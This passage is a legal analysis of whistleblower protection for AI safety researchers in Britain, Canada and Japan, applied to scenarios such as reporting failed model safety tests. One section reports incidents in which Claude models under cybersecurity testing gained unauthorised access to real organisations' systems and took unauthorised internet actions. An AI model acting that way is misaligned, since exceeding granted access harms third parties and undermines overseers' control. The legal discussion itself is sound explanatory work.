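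A contract can create the obligation too. Mr Osipov also reported breaches of an advisory agreement between his company and another business, and the judge accepted those reports. An AI researcher might report that her company had promised a customer a model that passed certain tests and then supplied one that failed them. The person in breach does not have to be her employer, so the American parent's failures count even though the British subsidiary employs her.

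Breaking an internal safety policy does not necessarily breach a legal obligation. In *Eiger Securities LLP v Korshunova* (2016), the Employment Appeal Tribunal distinguished breaches of legal obligations from conduct that is only immoral or against guidance. Miss Korshunova, who worked for a London broker, objected when her managing director used her account to trade with clients without telling them who he was. The first tribunal found that she reasonably believed he was breaking industry guidance or rules, and it decided in her favour. The appeal judge set that decision aside because the tribunal had not identified a legal obligation that she thought he had breached.

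The judge did not require a precise legal reference and accepted that some breaches are too obvious to need one. Her example was Bolton School v Evans, in which an employee broke into a school's computer system to show that pupils' private information was at risk. Few AI safety failures are as obviously unlawful as that.

Eiger is in some tension with Babula, and a paper from the barristers' chambers 11KBW suggests that lawyers may need to reassess Babula's impact because of it. The two cases can probably be reconciled. A worker may be mistaken about what the law requires, but she needs to have a legal obligation in mind, rather than a general sense that her company is behaving badly.

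It is therefore risky for the researcher to report only that "we broke our own release policy". If she thinks the release also breached California's SB 53, a statute on frontier AI developers, or the EU AI Act, she would do better to say so. She doesn't need to cite the section number or be right that the statute covers this model. Mr Osipov's fairly general references to company law and stock exchange regulations were enough, but his company had not contested that point at the first hearing, and the researcher's employer might.

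### Danger to health or safety

Danger to health or safety is often the best category for an AI worker because it does not depend on anyone breaking the law. The worker must reasonably believe that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". That person can be anyone, including someone outside Britain.

The whistleblower should expect questions about the details. In Babula, the requests for further information included how, when and by whom anyone's safety had been endangered. Such questions would be fairly easy to answer with test results showing that a model gives patients dangerous medical advice. They would be harder to answer with results showing that it invents legal citations, although those results might support a report in another category.

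The meaning of "likely" is a problem. Mr Kraus had warned the company Syltone that it might breach employment legislation, depending on what it did. The appeal tribunal held that a possible breach was not enough, because "likely" meant more probable than not. If that standard applies to safety reports, it could exclude some of the most important ones, such as a researcher's warning that a model has a 5% chance of helping someone kill thousands of people.

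She has a good answer, though it is inferred from the Act's wording, and no court has decided the point in an AI case. The Act refers to people being endangered, and people can be in danger without being likely to die. A 5% chance of a fatal accident seriously endangers everyone exposed to it. Once the company has released the model, she can also say that it is endangering people now, which requires no prediction.

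It is also unclear how much of Kraus is still good law. Thompsons' *Babula v Waltham Forest College* quotes the Court of Appeal as holding that "likely" does not imply that the whistleblower must be right. That helps a worker whose prediction turns out to be wrong, but it does not clearly settle how probable she must have thought the danger was. In a disability case, the House of Lords criticised government guidance for confusing "likely" with "probable", according to Thompsons' *SCA Packaging Ltd v Boyle*. The judges said that people regularly judge whether a risk deserves sensible precautions without working out whether its probability exceeds 50%. This describes AI safety work well, but a tribunal would not have to give "likely" the same meaning in a whistleblowing case.

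The researcher's legal position before a release may depend on how her managers respond. Mr Osipov had objected to plans to hire a contractor without inviting competing bids, because he said the company's contracts in Niger required them. His opponents relied on Kraus, arguing that nobody had signed the contract yet and that the tribunal had not considered whether a breach was more likely than not. The appeal judge gave this argument little weight because it was new and nobody had reassured Mr Osipov that the company would hold a tender or obtain a waiver. One reply to him read "not all are aligned with your view to tender". A researcher who warns that a model is unsafe has better grounds for thinking that people will be endangered if she is told that the launch date won't move than if her manager agrees to repeat the tests.

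A belief can also stop being reasonable as more evidence arrives. Mr Argence-Lafon first questioned the Vietnamese well claim, worth about $53.6 million, in November 2019. The tribunal accepted that his reports then and in May 2020 were protected. By September, a loss adjuster had answered his questions at length and brought in a colleague from Houston, and a second firm had reviewed the claim. All of them thought the insured event had probably happened. He still insisted the claim was invalid. The tribunal held that this belief was no longer reasonable, partly because he was not a drilling engineer.

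An AI company could try to use this decision by commissioning a second evaluation and telling the researcher that the matter is closed. But the experts in that case had addressed the underwriter's specific objections and had much more relevant expertise than he did. A safety researcher may know as much about the test as the people reviewing it. If the second evaluation leaves out the result that worried her, she can reasonably still believe there is a danger, and she should explain what the evaluation missed.

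### Concealment

A report that someone has hidden information can qualify too, but only if the information tends to show another relevant failure. The appeal tribunal rejected Mr Babula's concealment argument because it had already decided that he had no reasonable belief in a crime or a breach of a legal obligation. The Court of Appeal later disagreed with the tribunal's approach to reasonable belief, but the concealment category still depends on the others.

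Suppose the company publishes a safety report on the model that leaves out the failed test. The researcher must reasonably believe that the missing result tends to show, for example, a danger to users, and that someone left it out deliberately. A message telling staff to remove the result would be good evidence. If she has only the published report, the company can reply that it omitted dozens of results to save space. She should also report the danger itself, because that part of her disclosure does not depend on anyone's motives.

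### Whether the public can be outside Britain

Since June 2013, a worker has also had to reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest. Parliament added this condition because an earlier decision had allowed employees to claim whistleblower protection for complaints about their own contracts. The leading case is Chesterton v Nurmohamed, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Dobbie v Felton* (2021) quotes at length. The employee's disclosure in Chesterton concerned allegedly misstated accounts that affected the bonuses of about 100 senior managers, and he succeeded even though he was most worried about his own bonus.

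Lord Justice Underhill said in Chesterton that the main distinction is between disclosures that serve the worker's private interest and those that serve a wider one. He thought four factors could be useful: how many people the disclosure serves, how important their interests are and how badly the wrongdoing affects them, whether the wrongdoing is deliberate, and who the wrongdoer is. The researcher need not act mainly for the public's benefit. She can be angry about a missed promotion, as long as she genuinely and reasonably believes her report is in the public interest. She also need not act in good faith, although a tribunal can reduce compensation by up to 25% for bad faith (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

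Most reports about a widely available model will easily pass this test, because some of its users are in Britain. The case is harder if the company has released the model only in the United States, but neither the Act nor the reasoning in Chesterton limits the public to people in Britain. Such a limit would also fit badly with section 43B(2), which lets workers report wrongdoing abroad, because that wrongdoing mostly harms people abroad.

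The Osipov decision gives this view some support. When the appeal judge considered the public interest, she referred to the company's listing on the Australian Stock Exchange and to the interests of the Chinese national oil company whose data it held. She did not look for anyone in Britain who would benefit. But the employer does not seem to have argued that foreign interests were irrelevant, so the decision does not settle the question.

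A company could argue that "the public interest" in a British statute naturally means the interest of the British public, and that judges have already refused to extend whistleblower protection abroad on public interest grounds. The second point is weak because those cases were about workers abroad, and the researcher is in London. She should probably win. Lord Justice Underhill also warned tribunals not to replace the worker's view of the public interest with their own, since more than one view may be reasonable. His warning may not help her if a court rules that "public" means only people in Britain, but it would help wherever the law remains unclear.

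### When the disclosure is a crime abroad

Under section 43B(3), a disclosure does not qualify for protection if the person commits an offence by making it. If the offence is British, the researcher loses protection even when her concern is justified. The Act does not specify whether a foreign offence has the same effect. This could matter a great deal to AI staff, because evidence of a safety problem may include American trade secrets or technology whose export the United States restricts.

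The wording favours the researcher, because section 43B(2), which makes foreign law relevant, applies only "for the purposes of subsection (1)", the list of relevant failures. Parliament did not extend it to subsection (3), the exception for disclosures that are themselves offences. There is also a practical reason to read the exception narrowly. If every foreign offence counted, a country could make it a crime to criticise a state-owned company, and a worker in London who reported that company for bribery would lose her British protection.

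The company's best reply is that the word "offence" has no geographical limit, and that Parliament is unlikely to have wanted to protect someone who commits a serious crime in a friendly country. A tribunal might be especially likely to accept this argument if the researcher had sent restricted technology to a hostile government. The narrower reading still seems more likely to be right, but she would be unwise to rely on it when she can avoid the problem.

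A whistleblower can usually report a danger without committing an American crime. Telling her own manager about a failed test is very unlikely to be a trade secret crime, because the company already has the information. The American offence of stealing trade secrets also requires an intention to benefit someone other than the owner economically, which most whistleblowers don't have. Export controls are more of a problem, because sending controlled technical information to a person in another country can itself be an export. A first report can often describe the danger without including the model's code or weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). Even if section 43B(3) ignores American crimes, American prosecutors could still prosecute her after she won in a London tribunal.

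### Applying the rules to Anthropic's test incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic was testing the models' cybersecurity abilities with an outside firm, Irregular. It explained in September that it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet.

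Suppose a researcher at the British subsidiary had found the records before the company published anything, told her manager and then lost her job. Her report could still describe a relevant failure, wherever the servers and the three organisations were located.

She could reasonably suspect a crime when she first saw the records, since both American and British law prohibit unauthorised access to computers. Probably no one committed one, because the offences require intent and the staff seem to have thought that the test was isolated from the internet. Under Babula, the absence of a crime does not defeat her claim. Her belief would have been harder to defend, as Mr Argence-Lafon's was, if her manager had shown her the misconfiguration and she had kept alleging a crime.

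She could not rely on a legal obligation just by saying that the test was careless. She might add that the company had a legal duty to tell the three organisations, or that it had broken its contract with the testing firm. Any danger to health or safety would depend on which systems the models had entered. Access to a hospital's systems could endanger patients, while access to a shop's stock records probably would not.

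The public interest condition should not be difficult to meet. The misconfiguration was apparently accidental, which makes the case weaker than if it had been deliberate, but three organisations had an obvious interest in knowing about it. In Dobbie, the judge gave the example of a nurse who reports a single mistake with a patient's medicine. Her disclosure can be in the public interest even if the hospital corrects the mistake at once and nobody outside hears of it. If all three organisations were abroad, the company could argue that the British public was not involved, though a researcher could point out that a model able to enter their systems could enter British ones too.

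A concealment claim would depend heavily on timing. An instruction to keep the incidents secret could have supported one before publication, but the claim would be much harder to make afterwards, because Anthropic had described the incidents publicly and agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also acknowledged a separate incident in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet. The Institute had deliberately given that model internet access, so a researcher who reported the incident could not blame the same misconfiguration and would need to explain what had gone wrong and who was responsible.

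## Working out the protection of staff in Toronto

If the researcher worked in Toronto and told her manager about the failed safety tests, she would probably have no whistleblower claim. Ontario has no general whistleblower statute for private employers. Canada has no federal one either, according to the International Justice and Human Rights Clinic's *Protection of Whistleblowers* (2026), a submission to the UN Human Rights Committee. She would have to rely on narrower rules that each cover a particular kind of report, and on an ordinary wrongful dismissal claim.

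### Why the province matters

Canada's constitution leaves most employment law to the provinces. The Government of Ontario's *Part III*, a chapter of official guidance on employment standards, presumes that an employer is under provincial law. Federal law covers industries such as banking, airlines and telecommunications, including internet service providers. A company that offers a chatbot over the internet does not provide internet access, so it should be under provincial law, though this is an inference from cases about other businesses.

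A researcher in a Toronto bank's AI laboratory is probably covered by federal law instead. The Canada Labour Code lets most non-union employees challenge an unjust dismissal after a year's service, and they can win their jobs back. A researcher at an AI company in Toronto does not have this right.

Provincial laws differ from each other too. Saskatchewan protects workers who report likely offences to a "lawful authority", but Ontario has no equivalent law. In Merk v Ironworkers (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a lawful authority could include people inside the employer's organisation, so the Saskatchewan statute protected a union's office manager who had reported her bosses to the union's leaders.

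### Employment standards and workplace safety

Ontario's Employment Standards Act sets minimum terms such as holidays and notice. It applies to work in Ontario and to work elsewhere that is a continuation of work in Ontario. In one example in the guidance, a builder for an Ontario firm sometimes drove materials to the United States, built fast food outlets there and returned home. The Act covered the overtime he worked in the United States. By the same reasoning, it would cover a Toronto researcher who spent a month in San Francisco on a training run.

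The test is more mechanical than the British one. It doesn't matter where the employee lives, where she signed her contract or where the employer has its head office. Mr Karpowicz worked almost entirely in Michigan for a company based in Ontario, and his contract stated that the Act would apply. The Ontario Labour Relations Board still held that the Act did not apply, because his few meetings in Ontario were incidental to his work in Michigan.

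The Board applied the same approach to remote work in March 2025. Mr Pik said he was the chief technology officer of Cure Data, an Ontario company, and worked from Singapore. He argued that Singapore's law left him without equivalent protection. Knibutat (2025) explains in *International Remote Workers and the ESA* that the Board considered this irrelevant and held that an employee needs some physical presence in Ontario, so online meetings with colleagues there were not enough.

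So the Act applies to the Toronto researcher wherever the company trained its model, but its ban on reprisals (the Canadian term for retaliation) does not cover her report. Section 74 bars an employer from punishing someone for asserting her rights under the Act or helping to enforce it, as the Government of Ontario's *Part XVIII* sets out. This protects an engineer who complains about unpaid vacation pay, but not one who complains that a model is unsafe.

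The Occupational Health and Safety Act looks more promising because it deals with danger. Section 50 bars reprisals against a worker who follows the Act or seeks its enforcement. But the Act protects people at work in Ontario, not a company's customers. Suppose staff in Toronto are testing a warehouse robot, and the AI model that controls it keeps driving it at them. Section 50 should protect them if they report this, even if the model came from California. It would not protect them for reporting that a chatbot gives the public dangerous medical advice, even if some of that public is in Toronto.

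### Reports about securities law

The Ontario Securities Act offers much more money. Hicks Morley's *Securities Act Amendments Allow Employees to Bring a Civil Action for Reprisal* (2018) quotes section 121.5, which protects an employee who gives information to her employer, the Ontario Securities Commission, a recognised self-regulatory organisation or a law enforcement agency. She must reasonably believe that someone has broken Ontario securities law, or is about to.

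Torys' *Ontario court applies protection from reprisals provision in the Securities Act* (2025) describes McPherson v Global Growth Assets, the first case in which a court applied the section. Ian McPherson ran a company that sold education savings plans and was responsible for its compliance with securities law. An earlier chief executive had permanently lost the compliance role under a 2014 settlement with the regulator. In January 2019, the earlier chief executive's daughter, a director, told Mr McPherson that she would now report to the board rather than to him. He believed that this stopped him from supervising her as the law required, and he repeatedly raised it with the board, which dismissed him in February.

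The company said it dismissed him for poor performance, but the court did not believe its witnesses. The court held that an employer breaks the rule if the worker's report was any part of the reason for the dismissal. Cassels notes that the same standard applies to reprisals under the employment standards and workplace safety laws.

Mr McPherson received $5,379,808.22 plus interest. The Act allows a court to award twice what the employee would have earned between the reprisal and the court's order, and the judge did not reduce the award based on Mr McPherson's efforts to find other work. The award therefore grows the longer the case takes, which is unusual in employment law and gives the company a reason to settle. The judge refused separate damages for wrongful dismissal because the statutory award had already compensated Mr McPherson.

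The Toronto researcher could use this section only if her report concerned securities law as well as safety. A failed test is not a securities offence, but she could say that the parent had misled investors if it had told them the model passed.

She would then need a connection with Ontario. Canadian pension funds hold shares in Anthropic, for instance, and misleading an Ontario fund about a material risk could breach Ontario law even if an executive wrote the statement in San Francisco. The Supreme Court of Canada took a fairly broad view of the reach of provincial securities law in Sharp v Autorité des marchés financiers (2023), letting Quebec's tribunal proceed against four residents of British Columbia because the alleged share manipulation had a real and substantial connection with Quebec. But if the company misled only American investors, she would probably be reporting a breach of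 American law alone.

The section's wording also creates a risk for staff of subsidiaries. It protects "an employee of the person or company" who reports to that person or company. If an employee of a Canadian subsidiary emails only the parent's safety team, the subsidiary could argue that she never reported to her employer. That argument may well fail, particularly if the parent's managers supervise her, but she can avoid it by copying in a manager at the Canadian company.

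### Crimes and section 425.1

As of May 2026, section 425.1 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) makes it a crime across the country to punish an employee for reporting an offence to someone whose duties include enforcing "federal or provincial law". It is also a crime to threaten an employee to stop her from reporting. Both carry up to five years in prison.

The section does not cover a report that the company has broken only American law, such as California's SB 53 or an American fraud statute. The offence must be contrary to a federal or provincial Act or regulation, and "federal" in a Canadian statute means Canadian. Telling the FBI is unlikely to help either, because its agents enforce American law.

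The section has two other limits that matter to AI staff. It covers only offences already committed or under way, so a warning before a release may come too early to be protected. The suspected offender must also be the employer or one of its officers, employees or directors. The Toronto researcher's employer is the Canadian subsidiary, so a crime by the American parent might not count unless the same person was, say, a director of both. Under British law, a disclosure can be about anyone's wrongdoing.

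But the same conduct can break both American and Canadian law. Libman v The Queen (1985) is the leading case on when Canadian criminal law applies to conduct that crosses borders. Murray Libman ran a telephone sales room in Toronto, where his staff called people in the United States and persuaded them to buy worthless shares in companies supposedly mining gold in Costa Rica. The buyers sent their money to Central America, and some of it came back to him in Toronto. He argued that any fraud had happened abroad, where the victims lived and paid. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. It held that an offence needs a "real and substantial link" with Canada, and that it is enough for a significant part of the activity to have taken place there.

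If the company's Toronto sales team told customers in Ohio that the model had passed tests the team knew it had failed, the facts would be close to those in Libman. A researcher who reported the lie to the Toronto police would be reporting a possible Canadian fraud. If executives in San Francisco told the same customers the same lie, the link to Canada would be missing, even if she found the evidence on her computer in Toronto. The case is harder if the executives lied to customers in Canada. Those customers' losses are a real connection to Canada, and she would have a decent argument, but unlike these executives, Mr Libman organised his fraud from Toronto.

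Section 425.1 refers to an offence that the employee "believes" someone has committed, so she could argue that it protects her even if she is honestly mistaken about how far Canadian law extends. No court seems to have decided that point.

Whether anyone will enforce the section matters more than whether she committed an error. The International Justice and Human Rights Clinic found that there had been no prosecutions under it. A conviction would punish the employer, but she would not necessarily receive any money. The Clinic also criticises the Federal Court of Appeal's decision in Anderson v IMTT-Québec (2013), which it reads as requiring employees to use internal channels before going outside. A report to her manager does not by itself meet the section's conditions, but going straight to the police could breach her duty of loyalty. The safest order is usually to report internally, keep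 a record, and then go to the authorities if the company does nothing. If the company threatens her before then to stop her from going to the authorities, the section already applies.

Libman also helps bring the retaliation itself under Canadian law. If a manager in San Francisco orders the dismissal of someone in Toronto for talking to the police, the dismissal takes effect in Toronto, which should be a sufficient link to Canada. The section covers anyone acting for the employer or in authority over the employee.

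### Wrongful dismissal

An employee's most dependable claim is to reasonable notice of dismissal, or pay for the notice period, whether or not she blew the whistle. An Ontario employer can usually dismiss her without a good reason, as long as it provides one or the other. Judges set the notice period based on her age, length of service, job and chances of finding similar work, up to about two years. A contract can reduce this to the statutory minimum, but Ontario courts often strike out such terms because employers have drafted them badly.

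A researcher's claim does not depend on where the company trained the model, whether the model was dangerous or whom she told. But the claim is for pay in place of notice, so if she has worked there for a year she may receive only a few months' pay, and a court will not order the company to take her back. She can ask for more if the company dismissed her dishonestly or cruelly.

A Toronto researcher's shares may be worth more than her salary, and she can argue from Matthews v Ocean Nutrition (2020) that she is owed damages for shares that would have become hers during her notice period. David Matthews, a chemist, left after a senior manager had sidelined him for years. His employer was sold about 13 months later, and he would have received a bonus of about $1.1 million if he had still worked there. The Supreme Court of Canada awarded him the bonus because the sale fell within his 15-month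 notice period and the bonus plan did not clearly take away his right to damages. The researcher's argument is harder to make if the American parent promised the shares under a separate agreement, especially one governed by American law.

The company's best defence is that she gave it cause to dismiss her without notice, for example by publishing confidential test results. That defence is stronger if her claims are false. Nguyen (2025), in *Whistleblower Protection Denied for Employee Who Made Unsubstantiated Claims Against Employer*, discusses a unionised Jazz Aviation employee who repeatedly published allegations that the airline had acted illegally, including by bribing union officials. The arbitrator found no truth in them and denied him protection as a whistleblower. A researcher who has the results of a failed test is in a much stronger position, but she would still be wise to report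 the problem to her employer first.

### Suing the American parent in Ontario

An Ontario court has jurisdiction over a Canadian subsidiary based in the province. If the American parent objects to the court's jurisdiction, the court will apply Club Resorts v Van Breda (2012), a decision about two accidents in Cuba. Morgan Van Breda was paralysed when a metal structure collapsed on a resort beach, and Claude Charron drowned while scuba diving on a holiday booked through an Ontario travel agent. Both claims were against Club Resorts, a Cayman Islands company that managed the hotels.

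The Supreme Court of Canada allowed both cases to proceed in Ontario. It listed four connections that normally give a court jurisdiction over a claim for a civil wrong: the defendant is based in the province, does business there, committed the wrong there, or is being sued over something connected with a contract made there. Ms Van Breda's trip came from a contract made in Ontario, under which her partner would coach guests in return for the couple's stay. In the Charron case, the company did business in Ontario, where its representatives visited regularly and it benefited from an office. The court warned that a website or advertising alone would not be enough.

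A parent company that employs a Toronto engineer directly will struggle to argue that an Ontario court lacks jurisdiction. It has a better argument if it employs her through a subsidiary, because the Toronto office then belongs to a different company. She can reply that the parent's own managers regularly work there, or that she made her share agreement in Ontario. If she accepted the agreement online, however, the parent can argue that the contract was made in California, where it received her acceptance. Even if the court has jurisdiction, the parent can ask it to decline the case, but must show that a Californian court would be clearly more appropriate.

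The analysis differs if a contract has a forum clause, which specifies where disputes must be heard. In Douez v Facebook (2017), Deborah Douez of British Columbia sued Facebook for using members' names and pictures in advertisements. Facebook's terms required disputes to be heard in California, but the Supreme Court of Canada refused, by four votes to three, to enforce the clause. A claimant must usually show "strong cause" to escape a valid clause. The judges in the majority gave weight to Facebook's bargaining power, the importance of privacy and the value of having a local court interpret a local statute.

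In Uber v Heller (2020), David Heller, who delivered food in Ontario for $400 to $600 a week, claimed that Uber's drivers were employees. His contract required arbitration in the Netherlands, and starting it would have cost him US$14,500, most of a year's income. The court held that the arbitration clause was unconscionable, meaning that the parties had unequal bargaining power and the resulting deal was unfairly bad for the weaker one.

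These cases may not help the Toronto researcher. She earns far more than Mr Heller, and a hearing in San Francisco would be expensive for her but possible. In Irwin v Protiviti (2022), the Ontario Court of Appeal left a dismissal claim to arbitration where the employee was well paid and had taken legal advice before signing. The researcher's best argument is probably closer to the one in Douez, because a claim under the Ontario Securities Act would raise questions of local law that an Ontario court should answer. A dispute only about the parent's shares would be easier to send to California.

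### The difference in Montreal

Quebec settles much of this in its Civil Code. Under article 3149, a worker who lives in Quebec can bring a claim about her employment contract there, and her employer cannot enforce a clause waiving that right. She does not need to be poor or show strong cause. Mr Daramola, an Oracle employee in Montreal, instead sued in California under American law and lost. Under article 3118, a choice of Californian law cannot deprive a worker of the mandatory protections of the place where she usually works. The parent company could still argue that a separate share agreement is not an employment contract.

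Quebec's labour standards law also has a wider reach than Ontario's. It can cover a Quebec resident who works entirely outside the province, as long as her employer has a business in Quebec. Most employees with two years' service can challenge a dismissal made without good and sufficient cause, and the labour tribunal can reinstate them. This helps a safety researcher a great deal, because she doesn't have to show that her report concerned a listed offence.

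The same law directly protects some disclosures, mainly those about wrongdoing connected with public bodies. If the company supplied the failed model to a public hospital in Montreal, a report about the danger to patients might be protected. If it supplied the model only to private customers, she would probably have to rely on the general rule about dismissal.

### Privacy reports and the bills of 2026

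Another federal protection suits AI staff better than section 425.1 in some cases. Under the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), an employer may not punish someone who reports a breach of the privacy rules to the Privacy Commissioner in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Contractors count as employees. The suspected offender can be "the employer or any other person", so the researcher could report the American parent. She can also ask the Commissioner to keep her identity confidential.

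This would not help with a failed safety test unless the test revealed a privacy problem, such as a model that repeats Canadians' medical records from its training data. Training a model in the United States can still break Canadian privacy law. In 2021, Canadian privacy commissioners found that Clearview AI, a New York company, had broken Canadian law by collecting photographs of people in Canada from the internet.

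The protection may soon change. Bill C-36, introduced in June 2026, would repeal the privacy part of that Act and move enforcement to a new commissioner, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. The bill does not revive the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, an earlier proposal that never passed. That proposal would have made some harmful uses of AI criminal, so section 425.1 could have protected employees who reported them.

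Another bill, C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), deals directly with chatbots. It was at second reading in July 2026. It would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to file safety plans with a new commission, including summaries of their research on harmful behaviour. Anyone in Canada could send the commission information. An employee of the company that operates the chatbot could ask the commission to keep her name confidential, but the sections on these submissions contain no ban on reprisals.

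Section 425.1 might partly fill that gap. Under the bill, failing to reduce a risk would bring an administrative penalty rather than a criminal one, so reporting it would not be reporting an offence. But giving the commission misleading information would be an offence, so a researcher who reported that the company had left a failed test out of its safety plan could be better protected than one who reported the failure itself. Subsidiaries are a problem under this bill too. If the American parent operates the chatbot, a Toronto researcher employed by the Canadian company may not be "an employee of the operator", and might have no right to confidentiality.

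The federal government was also considering broader rules. Its consultation on AI transparency closed in September, and Geist (2026) recommended in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* requiring companies to publish their safety policies. Such a law could give the researcher a Canadian legal duty to point to, which she now lacks.

### What the Toronto researcher can claim

Suppose she had worked there for a year and told only her manager that the model had failed its tests. None of the statutory reprisal rules would cover her report, but she could claim notice pay from the subsidiary. If a court set her notice at three months, she would get £37,500, based on the £150,000 salary from the London example. If her £400,000 of shares vested evenly over four years, she could argue for another £25,000. She would lose the other £375,000 of shares.

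Suppose she also told her manager that the parent had lied about the tests to investors, including an Ontario pension fund. If she reasonably believed that the lie broke Ontario securities law, and her report was any part of the reason for her dismissal, she could claim double pay. After two years of litigation, that would be £600,000 for salary alone. It is unclear whether a court would also double the shares. Mr McPherson's award included a discretionary bonus, but his own employer had promised it.

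## Working out the protection of staff in Tokyo and Seoul

A safety researcher in Tokyo or Seoul usually has much better protection against dismissal than one in Toronto. Because she works in Japan or South Korea, she can rely on local employment law even if her contract specifies Californian law. But the two countries' whistleblower statutes protect only reports about breaches of the domestic laws they list. In Britain, by contrast, section 43B(2) lets a worker report a breach of any country's law. Local law in Tokyo or Seoul may therefore cover the researcher but not her disclosure, especially if it is about a model that her company trained and tested in California.

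### The law that governs a job in Tokyo

An employer and a worker in Japan can choose which country's law governs her contract. But Article 12 of the Act on General Rules for Application of Laws still lets the worker insist on specific mandatory rules from the country most closely connected with the contract. The Act presumes that this is the country where she is supposed to work or, if her job has no identifiable place of work, the country of the office that hired her (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on General Rules for Application of Laws*, 2006).

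A researcher whose contract specifies Californian law must tell her employer which Japanese rules she wants to apply. If she argues only that her dismissal was unfair, a court may decide the claim under Californian law, which lets employers dismiss most workers without giving a reason. She can still make the request after the dispute has begun, according to a 2020 guide by the law firm Ushijima & Partners for Multilaw, a network of law firms. If she is dismissed, she should therefore write to her employer that she wants to apply article 16 of the Labour Contract Act, Japan's general rule against unfair dismissal, and article 3 of the Whistleblower Protection Act. Article 3 may apply even if she doesn't ask, since criminal penalties now support it, but she loses nothing by naming it.

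If the contract doesn't specify a governing law, Japanese law is presumed to govern all of it and she needs no such letter. The company can try to rebut this presumption, which is based on her place of work. It would have a reasonable argument against a San Francisco engineer who spent three months in the Tokyo office, but a very weak one against someone who lives and works in Tokyo.

The rules on where a worker can sue are just as favourable. Under article 3-4 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a worker whose contract requires her to work in Japan can sue her employer there, even if it is a foreign company with no Japanese subsidiary. Mondaq's *Legal Issues For Foreign Employers When Dismissing Employees Working In Japan* concludes that a foreign company that dismisses someone working in Japan cannot realistically avoid the risk of a lawsuit there.

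A forum clause in her employment contract is unlikely to change this. Article 3-7 gives effect to an advance agreement about employment disputes in only two situations. The first is when the parties make the agreement as the employment ends and it names the country where she was then working. Even then, it adds a court without excluding others. The second is when the worker uses the clause herself, by suing in the court it names or by relying on it when her employer sues her. A clause sending all disputes to San Francisco would not stop her from suing in Tokyo, whether she signed it on her first day or in a severance agreement. Japan's Arbitration Act also voids agreements between a worker and her employer to arbitrate future disputes.

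These rules apply to employers, so they clearly help her against the Japanese subsidiary that employs her. But an American parent that only promised her shares can argue that it was never her employer.

### Which reports the Japanese statute covers

Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act protects a worker who reports that a "reportable fact" has occurred or is about to occur. Article 2 defines a reportable fact as a crime under the Act or a listed law, or conduct for which one of those laws imposes an administrative fine. It also includes conduct that can lead to a crime or fine if the offender then disobeys a regulator. The list had 509 laws on 1 June 2026, according to *公益通報ハンドブック* (2026), a handbook for whistleblowers and employers from the Consumer Affairs Agency, the government body responsible for the Act.

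The handbook uses food labelling to explain the last kind of reportable fact. When a company breaks the labelling standards, the regulator first gives it an instruction, then an order. The company faces a criminal penalty only if it disobeys the order. A worker can still report the original breach, because it is the first step towards a penalty.

Many of the listed laws could apply to an AI company, including the Penal Code and the laws on personal information, copyright, medical devices, misleading advertising, financial products and unauthorised access to computers. None of them makes it an offence to release a model that has failed the developer's own safety tests. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties, so a breach of it would not be a reportable fact even if the Act were on the list.

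A listed law must also apply to what the company did. Copyright law is a good example of one that often won't. If engineers in California copied Japanese novels to train the model, they generally made those copies under American copyright law, and a Tokyo employee who reports them may be reporting no Japanese offence. The Penal Code has a similar limit. It makes fraud a crime, but it does not usually apply to an American executive who misleads American investors in San Francisco. (It can apply to a Japanese executive who does the same thing, because it covers frauds that Japanese citizens commit abroad.)

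Japan's privacy law reaches further, because it applies to foreign companies that handle the personal information of people in Japan to supply them with goods or services, even if the companies do this abroad. In June 2023, Japan's privacy regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive information, such as medical histories, for training without people's consent. A worker in Tokyo who had reported the same problem would have had a good argument that it was a reportable fact, because a company that ignores the regulator's orders commits an offence. The regulator has since proposed relaxing the consent rules for some AI development, so the current rules are worth checking before relying on this example.

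Officials seem to have paid little attention to the question of foreign law. The Agency's basic questions and answers about the Act, included in the handbook, do not deal with foreign companies, foreign laws or staff abroad. The Act itself makes some points clear. It defines a business operator as any organisation, or any individual in business, with no exception for foreign companies. But the list names only Japanese statutes, so a breach of California's SB 53 is not a reportable fact, however dangerous it is. Whether a Japanese company's employee in San Francisco could use the Act is much less certain.

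### Reporting the parent, and reporting to it

The Act also limits whose wrongdoing a worker can report. It covers the business she provides her labour to, which is usually her employer, and that business's officers, staff and agents when they are acting in that business. If her employer works for another business under a contract and she does that work, she can report wrongdoing by that other business too. The handbook's examples of such contracts include cleaning, consulting and the regular supply of goods.

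This rule could be very useful to subsidiary staff, though no published case seems to apply it to an AI company. If a Tokyo subsidiary charges its parent for research, as OpenAI's British one does, a researcher who works on the parent's models can argue that the parent is her employer's client and that she can therefore report its offences too. The argument is weaker if the subsidiary only sells the model in Japan and the researcher is not involved in any work for the parent. She would then do better to report the subsidiary's own conduct, such as repeating a false claim to customers.

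The same rule helps an engineer who installs models for customers. Suppose her company has a contract to help a Tokyo hospital use the company's model, and she discovers that the hospital is breaking medical device law. She can report the hospital's offence, just as she could report one by her own company.

To report to someone inside the business, she only has to think that a reportable fact has occurred or is about to occur, and telling her manager can be enough. A business can also designate an outside recipient in its internal rules, and the handbook gives the example of a hotline shared by a whole corporate group. An email to the parent's safety team is less certain to count, but it should if the subsidiary has designated that team or if the parent is a client in the sense described above. Otherwise she should copy in a manager in Tokyo.

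The conditions are stricter if she reports outside the company. She can report to a Japanese authority with power over the problem if she has reasonable grounds to believe in it, which requires more than rumour. Without such grounds, she can still report to the authority if she submits a signed account of what happened and why she thinks action is needed. A report to a newspaper requires reasonable grounds plus one of six further conditions. For example, she may have reported internally in writing and heard nothing about an investigation for 20 days, or someone's life or health may be in imminent danger. Even then, the report must be about a reportable fact, so she isn't protected if no listed law covers the danger, however serious it is.

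### What changed on 1 December 2026

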